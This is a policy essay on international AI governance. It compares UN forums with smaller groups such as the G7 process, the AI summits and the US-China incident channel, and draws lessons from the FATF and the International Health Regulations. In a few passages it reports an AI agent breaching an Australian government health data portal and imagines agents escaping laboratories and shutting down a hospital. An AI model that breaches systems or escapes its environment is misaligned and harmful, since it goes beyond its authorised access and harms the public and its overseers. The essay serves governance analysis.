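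Technical choices can also be political. Early drafts of the EU code listed large-scale discrimination among the risks that every developer of a highly capable model had to assess. The third draft made it optional, and the final code requires developers to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Experiments cannot settle whether discrimination belongs on that list. States can reduce this problem by choosing the risks themselves and asking experts only how to measure them, but diplomats would then have to resolve some of the slowest arguments again.

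Governments compete for influence over technical bodies for the same reason. In November 2026 Russia sought a seat on the ITU's Radio Regulations Board, which considers complaints about interference with satellite signals. The ITU had earlier upheld complaints against Russia, according to UNN's *Russia seeks leadership positions at the UN telecommunications agency*, which relays a Reuters report. Such posts are not purely technical, so it would help to have rules that make members step aside from cases involving their own country.

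States without their own specialists may lose influence if the real decisions move to technical committees. EU Cyber Direct expects most of the expertise in the thematic groups to come from well-funded European and North American organisations unless states intervene. It adds that many delegations have no regular contact with experts at home, so even good advice may not reach them in a form they can use.

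But keeping the detail in a diplomatic plenary gives those states no more specialists and can leave them with fewer, as the first accreditation round did. ICAO's procedure offers a partial remedy, since every member can comment on a draft before the 36 Council members vote. For the thematic groups, Colombia has asked for simultaneous interpretation, and Kiribati, whose capital is far from New York, calls remote participation non-negotiable. Both measures would cost little compared with building an AI testing institute in every country, and they would let small delegations question the experts before deciding whether to accept their advice.

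## Dividing the work between universal forums and smaller groups

Interpretation and remote access would help small delegations question experts, but 193 governments would still need time to agree on what to do with the answers. Another remedy is to let a few capable states act first, while the UN supplies general principles, a seat for every country and the legitimacy that a small group lacks. The fourth premise of the argument that slow diplomacy is fatal is that no other body can act in the meantime, and this remedy would undermine that premise if it works.

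### How few countries are enough?

Moisés Naím (2009), a former Venezuelan trade minister, made the best-known case for small groups in his *Foreign Policy* essay *Minilateralism*. Frustrated by trade and climate talks that had dragged on for years, he proposed inviting only the smallest number of countries that could make the largest difference to a given problem. For climate change he suggested about twenty, because the twenty biggest polluters produced three quarters of the world's greenhouse gases. Other countries could join once the group had reached a deal.

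For frontier AI, the smaller group could have as few as two members. The United States and China together have 90% of the computing power in the world's 500 leading AI supercomputers, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, so an agreement between them could cover nearly every frontier developer.

Other tasks need more countries. A rule enforced through the supply of AI chips would also need Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, where companies make the chips, the memory or the manufacturing equipment. A system for warning the victims of escaped agents would need to include countries that build no frontier models. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* mentions that an OpenAI agent breached a government health data portal in Australia, which would not be a member of a two-country group.

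### What a regime complex is

In practice, governments set up new bodies when existing ones disappoint them, and the old ones keep operating. Nobody assigns some tasks to small groups and others to the UN. Political scientists call the result a regime complex, meaning several institutions that deal with overlapping parts of one problem, usually with no clear hierarchy among them.

Keohane and Victor (2011) applied the idea to climate policy in *The Regime Complex for Climate Change*. They placed a regime complex between a single comprehensive treaty and a set of unrelated agreements, and argued that it could work better than a comprehensive treaty that states were not ready for. States can move ahead on one issue without settling the others, and change one institution without reopening the rest. But Keohane and Victor also warned that such a system can become incoherent, and they wanted to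 judge it by its fairness and accountability as well as its results.

The two levels later worked together on climate policy. In November 2014 the United States and China jointly announced national emissions targets, and in December 2015 almost every country adopted the Paris Agreement. The announcement bound nobody else, but it weakened each country's long-standing excuse that the other was not acting. The United States has since left the Paris Agreement twice, which shows that a great power can abandon a universal effort it has led.

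Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, describes how governments have both added AI to the agendas of existing organisations and created new forums for it. Few states take part continuously in the most important ones. Matthijs Maas sees some value in this arrangement because institutions can experiment and learn from one another. Chesterman finds that view rather optimistic at a time when the legitimacy of international law may be at its lowest point. He adds that norms which begin in small, like-minded groups take time to spread, and that everyone else may not have that time.

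### How fast the small groups have been

The table measures the time from each initiative's launch to its first agreed text. For the later AI summits, it measures from the end of the previous summit.

| Initiative | Output | Months | What was binding |
|---|---|---|---|
| G7 Hiroshima process, May 2023 | Principles and a code of conduct for AI developers, October 2023 | 5 | Nothing |
| Bletchley summit, announced June 2023 | Declaration by 28 countries and the EU, November 2023 | 5 | Nothing |
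| Seoul summit | Safety commitments by 16 companies, May 2024 | 7 | Nothing |
| Paris summit | Declaration by about 60 countries, February 2025 | 9 | Nothing |
| New Delhi summit | Declaration by nearly 90 countries and international organisations, February 2026 | 12 | Nothing |
| US-China dialogue, May 2026 | Agreement to set up an incident channel, September 2026 | 4 | Nothing yet |
| White House accord | Promises by six American companies, September 2026 | 2.5 at most, if the July attack prompted it | Nothing |
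| Council of Europe AI convention, April 2022 | Treaty text, May 2024 | 25 | The whole treaty, for states that ratify it |

Small groups have produced voluntary texts quickly. But the only binding agreement in the table, which exempts national security, took more than two years, even though its negotiators came mostly from Europe and a few like-minded countries. Having fewer states therefore does not remove the delay that comes with legal obligations.

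The G7 process is the closest match to the UN's cyber norms. It took five months to produce an agreed code with eleven actions for developers, such as testing models before release and reporting serious incidents. The UN expert group took eleven months to agree on eleven norms, but it had to satisfy Russia and China as well as the United States, and its norms addressed governments instead of companies. The G7's code was also slow to reach developers. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, started asking companies to report on how they applied the code only in February 2025. It published the first reports, from about twenty organisations, that April, 23 months after the G7 process began.

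The AI summits have lost some of the advantages of a small group. As more countries signed, the gap between summits grew from under seven months to a year, about the same as the gap between Global Dialogues. The subject changed as well. Bletchley focused on dangerous capabilities, but Chesterman recounts that many people at the Paris meeting saw it more as a trade show than a forum on managing AI. The New Delhi declaration gave more space to access, skills and economic growth.

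The AI safety institutes and the International AI Safety Report, which came out of the Bletchley summit, have lasted better than the summit's declaration. Both are still useful, although neither can make a company change a model.

### Promises missed or left unsigned

In Seoul, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the Paris summit. Each framework was to state what level of risk the company would consider intolerable. The companies also promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risk below that level. Four more companies joined later, making twenty. By March 2025, a month after the deadline, METR counted twelve published frameworks.

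No state could penalise the other eight, but outsiders could cite the promises. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments by releasing a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March without detailed safety information. Google said it was honouring its commitments.

The United States and Britain declined to sign the Paris declaration. Britain complained that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address national security, while Vice President JD Vance warned the summit against excessive regulation. A year later the United States endorsed the New Delhi declaration. That declaration was less demanding of frontier developers, so its larger number of signatures is poor evidence of progress on safety.

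The White House accord involves only one government, but that government has jurisdiction over most of the leading developers. According to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026), the companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee on safety. Other countries would benefit if the companies kept these promises, but those countries did not help write them and have no formal way to complain if a company breaks one.

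### The US-China dialogue

American and Chinese officials had already discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024, but no second round followed. That November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*, an AFP report, notes that little further cooperation resulted.

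Presidents Xi and Trump agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start a new intergovernmental dialogue on AI. The two governments held the first session in September during a round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). On 25 September, four months after the Beijing agreement, they announced a channel for AI incidents.

The United States and China had not settled how the channel would work. The announcement gave no starting date, and the Greek technology site InfoCom notes that it did not specify which incidents would justify using the channel or what information each side would share. The American statement refers to "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, while the Chinese one refers to artificial intelligence. The two governments also counted their meetings differently. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global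 governance* reports that the American administration described the talks planned for November as the first.

Trump and Xi met again for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, at a summit of Asian and Pacific economies. Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day Trump announced that the two countries would set up "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he did not say what the guardrails would be, when the governments would negotiate them or how they would apply.

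Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the talks for the United States, said the presidents had also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions. This goes further than the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons. But the governments have not explained how anyone would monitor compliance, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that they still have to decide which operations count as major and how much human involvement is enough.

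Officials planned the next round of the dialogue for 27 November, according to the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. Bessent had said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. People close to the Chinese negotiators wanted more, according to *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, an article from 玉渊谭天, an account run by China's state broadcaster. They wanted common risk grades and rules on which incidents governments should report, how quickly, with what information, and with what consequences for failing to do so.

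The US-China dialogue is vulnerable to other disputes because it takes place within the trade talks. In May, Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University suggested that discussing chip exports in separate meetings might create a better atmosphere. On 16 November, three days before the presidents met, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, and China objected. The trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

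Experts disagree about how much further the talks can go. VOA reports that Chris McGuire, a former American security official, told a Council on Foreign Relations panel that September's results might already be close to the most that current relations allow. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, says Trump's confidence in America's lead makes him more willing to talk, but considers an AI arms control treaty very unlikely for the foreseeable future. Two governments can thus announce a measure within months, but the announcement may leave most of the hard questions for later, much as a UN text does.

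### What the UN did in Geneva

Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting* lists four themes for the first Global Dialogue in July 2026: the opportunities and wider effects of AI, divides between and within countries, safety, and human rights.

According to IISD, a Canadian think tank, Guterres set four priorities: safety, red lines, capacity and transparency. Many speakers were more concerned with unequal access than with the most dangerous models. ITU's *Global Dialogue addresses AI risks and disparities* reports that nearly a quarter of the world's people still do not use the internet, and that developing countries need help evaluating AI, setting standards for government purchases and reporting incidents. Urvashi Aneja, who runs a research studio in India, called the lack of capacity to oversee AI one of the least-discussed AI divides. Costa Rica's technology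 minister, Paula Bogantes Zamora, argued that effective governance connects different approaches through shared standards and evidence, without requiring every country to do the same thing.

Because states did not have to negotiate a text, the Geneva meeting was easy to hold on schedule, but it was hard to use afterwards because no government had made a new commitment there.

China and the United States disagree about how their bilateral talks should relate to the UN. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman called the talks an "important pathway" to good global AI governance and said the UN should have a central role. The United States has rejected that role. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. Trump told leaders in Shenzhen that he opposed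 "any form of globalist regulation", according to Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*. A day later he announced the joint guardrails with Xi, so he seems to object more to universal rules than to rules he negotiates himself.

Other governments at the Shenzhen summit wanted more. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, called the lack of global governance an "enormous risk" and said it was past time to develop international frameworks.

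### If the tracks stay separate

The simplest arrangement is to have no formal link between the UN and smaller groups. The groups work at their own speed, and the UN holds its meetings whether or not they succeed.

An arrangement between two governments may be good enough for an emergency between two great powers. If an AI agent from one country got into the other's infrastructure, each government would want to know quickly whether the other had ordered an attack. In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union had their hotline working ten weeks after they signed the agreement to create it, without UN approval. They only needed a secure line between two capitals, though, and did not first have to agree on what counted as an incident.

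A hotline is also useless if nobody answers. After the United States shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The same could happen during an AI incident, particularly if one side suspected a deliberate attack.

Separate tracks would leave other countries poorly protected. Suppose an AI agent escaped from an American laboratory, passed through servers in China and shut down a hospital in Kenya. The American and Chinese governments could reassure each other within the hour and never tell the Kenyan government what had happened. They might prefer secrecy, because an explanation could reveal a software flaw or embarrass a company.

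The lack of a link would be worse for an evaluation standard. China is outside the network of institutes that test models together. If it developed its own tests, a government choosing between an American and a Chinese model could receive two reassuring scores with no way to compare them.

### How small-group rules can spread

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) shows how a small group can write rules that most of the world later adopts. The G7 created it in July 1989 to fight money laundering. It had members from fifteen countries and the European Commission. Nine months later, it published forty recommendations for governments, including requiring banks to identify their customers and report suspicious payments. The recommendations are not legally binding, but more than 200 countries and territories have now committed to them.

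The standards of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) spread largely because of pressure. FATF members review one another's laws, and regional bodies review countries outside the group. In 2000 the FATF began naming places that did not cooperate, starting with 15, and most changed their laws within a few years to get off the list. Being listed puts financial pressure on a country. In 2021 the IMF economists Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated that capital inflows fall by an average of 7.6% of GDP when the FATF puts a country on its "grey list" of places under increased monitoring.

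The UN Security Council endorsed the FATF's standards only in July 2005, when Resolution 1617 strongly urged all member states to apply them. The FATF had issued its first forty recommendations fifteen years earlier and had added special ones on terrorist financing almost four years earlier. The Council gave the standards wider authority, but the FATF had already made most countries take them seriously.

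Adopting the rules did not solve the problem they were meant to address. In 2011 the UN's drugs and crime office estimated that authorities seized or froze less than 1% of the criminal money moving through the financial system. Some governments also pass the required laws mainly to satisfy the reviewers. A widely accepted AI test could fail in the same way if companies learned to pass it without making their models safer.

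An incident hotline could borrow part of this model. The United States and China could publish their definition of an AI incident and their reporting form, and other governments could use them in their own agreements. Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant, told VOA that both countries would first need domestic systems that make major AI companies report serious incidents, and then a threshold for notifying each other. If they published these rules too, Australia would not have to write its own. The Security Council could later urge every state to adopt them, which would be easier if two of its permanent members had written the text.

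It is less clear what would make an evaluation standard spread. The FATF's members controlled the largest financial centres, so they could put pressure on small countries that needed access to banks. But the frontier AI developers whose conduct matters most are in the most powerful countries. The United States could refuse advanced chips to a foreign data centre that ignored the standard, but a group without the United States would have little such power over an American laboratory. The FATF model therefore suits rules for countries that host or import AI better than limits on the companies that create it.

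China's absence from the group that writes the standard would also matter more than it did in finance. The FATF admitted China in 2007, seventeen years after the first recommendations, and the early rules worked reasonably well without it. A standard for frontier models that did not cover Chinese developers for that long would be of little use.

### A universal mandate for a smaller body

States can also start by all agreeing on a purpose and a few limits, then leave the work to a smaller body with technical staff. They take this approach to disease outbreaks under the International Health Regulations, which bind almost every country.

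Each government has a contact point that can be reached at any hour. When a government learns of a worrying event, it considers whether the event could seriously affect public health, is unusual or unexpected, could spread to other countries, or could lead to restrictions on travel or trade. If at least two of these apply, the government must notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours. WHO's staff then assess the information and warn others without waiting for 196 parties to agree.

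A similar procedure could work for AI agents. The questions might be whether the agent left its test environment, whether it reached systems in another country, whether it is still active and whether it could cause serious damage. States could build on the Global Mechanism's existing worldwide directory of contacts for cyber incidents. A small technical team could receive the reports and pass warnings to the countries affected.

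Creating the mandate would be slow. Governments asked for new health regulations in 1995 and adopted them in 2005, after an outbreak of SARS, a severe respiratory disease, had shown why they were needed. The rules took effect in 2007. WHO could then act in days, but it still depended on governments for information. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, critics accused China of sharing evidence too slowly, and WHO had no power to make it share more. An AI incident centre would have the same weakness, and companies would hold much of the evidence.

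An evaluation standard would fit a universal mandate less well. The General Assembly could ask a group of testing institutes to maintain a list of recommended tests, by majority vote if the United States objected. The institutes could change the list as models reached top scores on existing tests. But they would need access to the models, and American companies might refuse if their government opposed the arrangement. For now, a quick agreement between the countries with access would probably produce better tests, though more governments would trust results produced under a universal mandate.

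These tasks therefore call for different combinations of universal forums and smaller groups. Washington and Beijing should set up a hotline without waiting for the UN, but they could promise to notify any third country whose systems an agent has reached. For evaluations, a small group could develop the tests and let every state comment before the methods became final, as ICAO does with aviation standards. Chinese specialists would need to help draft the tests, not just comment on them.

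### Who is left outside

In a 2024 report, the UN's advisory body on AI looked at seven prominent initiatives and counted 118 countries outside the main AI governance talks. According to Chesterman, only the G7 members belonged to all seven. Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026) contrasts this with the Global Dialogue, where all 193 member states can speak on an equal footing.

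The number is probably lower now, since the New Delhi declaration attracted many countries that had signed nothing before. But endorsing a finished declaration gives a government much less influence than helping to draft it. Naím answered this objection by arguing that a small group's agreement can be a starting point that other countries join later. The FATF's history suggests that those countries may accept the rules under the threat of losing money.

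A country without testing experts may still gain more from a working warning system it did not design than from an equal vote on one that is never built. This argument holds as long as the small group reduces a danger for everyone, but it is much less convincing when the group decides who may buy chips or whose models count as safe, because its members then profit from their own rules.

### Rules that others reject

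Leaving countries out can also defeat a rule. The Council of Europe finished its cybercrime treaty in 2001, and many countries far from Europe joined it. Russia objected to a provision on access to data across borders and never joined. Instead, it sponsored the process that led to the UN cybercrime convention of 2024.

Critics and supporters of small groups can both cite this example. States that had no part in the first treaty resented it enough to demand another, which took the UN years of work. But dozens of countries had a working agreement in the meantime, and its wording made the later treaty easier to write. A small group can reduce the risk of rejection by publishing drafts, inviting objections and letting other states join on the same terms, but these steps would not overcome a real conflict of interest.

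### Rival groups

The number of separate AI groups is growing. In July 2025 China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with headquarters in Shanghai. That December the United States and several partners launched Pax Silica to secure AI supply chains; China is not a member. If each group adopted its own tests and incident rules, smaller countries might have to choose between groups, and companies could look for the most lenient rules.

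Membership is not yet that rigid. Australia, an American ally, agreed in November 2026 to start its own dialogue with China on AI safety, governance and applications, according to 聯合新聞網's *大陸澳洲共建AI對話機制 將針對安全、治理和應用交換意見*. Countries with links to both sides could pass information between them and ask each to recognise some of the other's tests. Keohane and Victor would count this overlap as a strength. But it could disappear if Washington or Beijing made its partners choose sides, and the November chip restrictions show that security concerns can interrupt cooperation even while the leaders get on well.

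### A UN of statements only

One objection to dividing the work is that if small groups take the urgent decisions, the UN may be left with only speeches. The first Global Dialogue gives this objection some support. It ended without a commitment, and less than three months later the United States and China announced an incident channel. Ministers have limited time, and they may stop attending a meeting if what they say there doesn't affect any decisions.

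A government can take part in small groups and still use the UN, as China does. The greater danger is that the United States treats bilateral deals as a replacement for universal talks, as Trump's remarks in Shenzhen suggest. The UN could then endorse or extend only what the two governments chose to disclose.

The second Dialogue, in May 2027, could deal with part of this problem without a treaty. Its co-chairs could invite the United States and China to present their definition of an AI incident, and ask Australia and other affected countries what information they had needed and when they received it. States could then try to agree that a government that learns of an escaped agent should warn every country whose systems the agent has reached. If the United States refused to join, the other states could still record what they expected of it.
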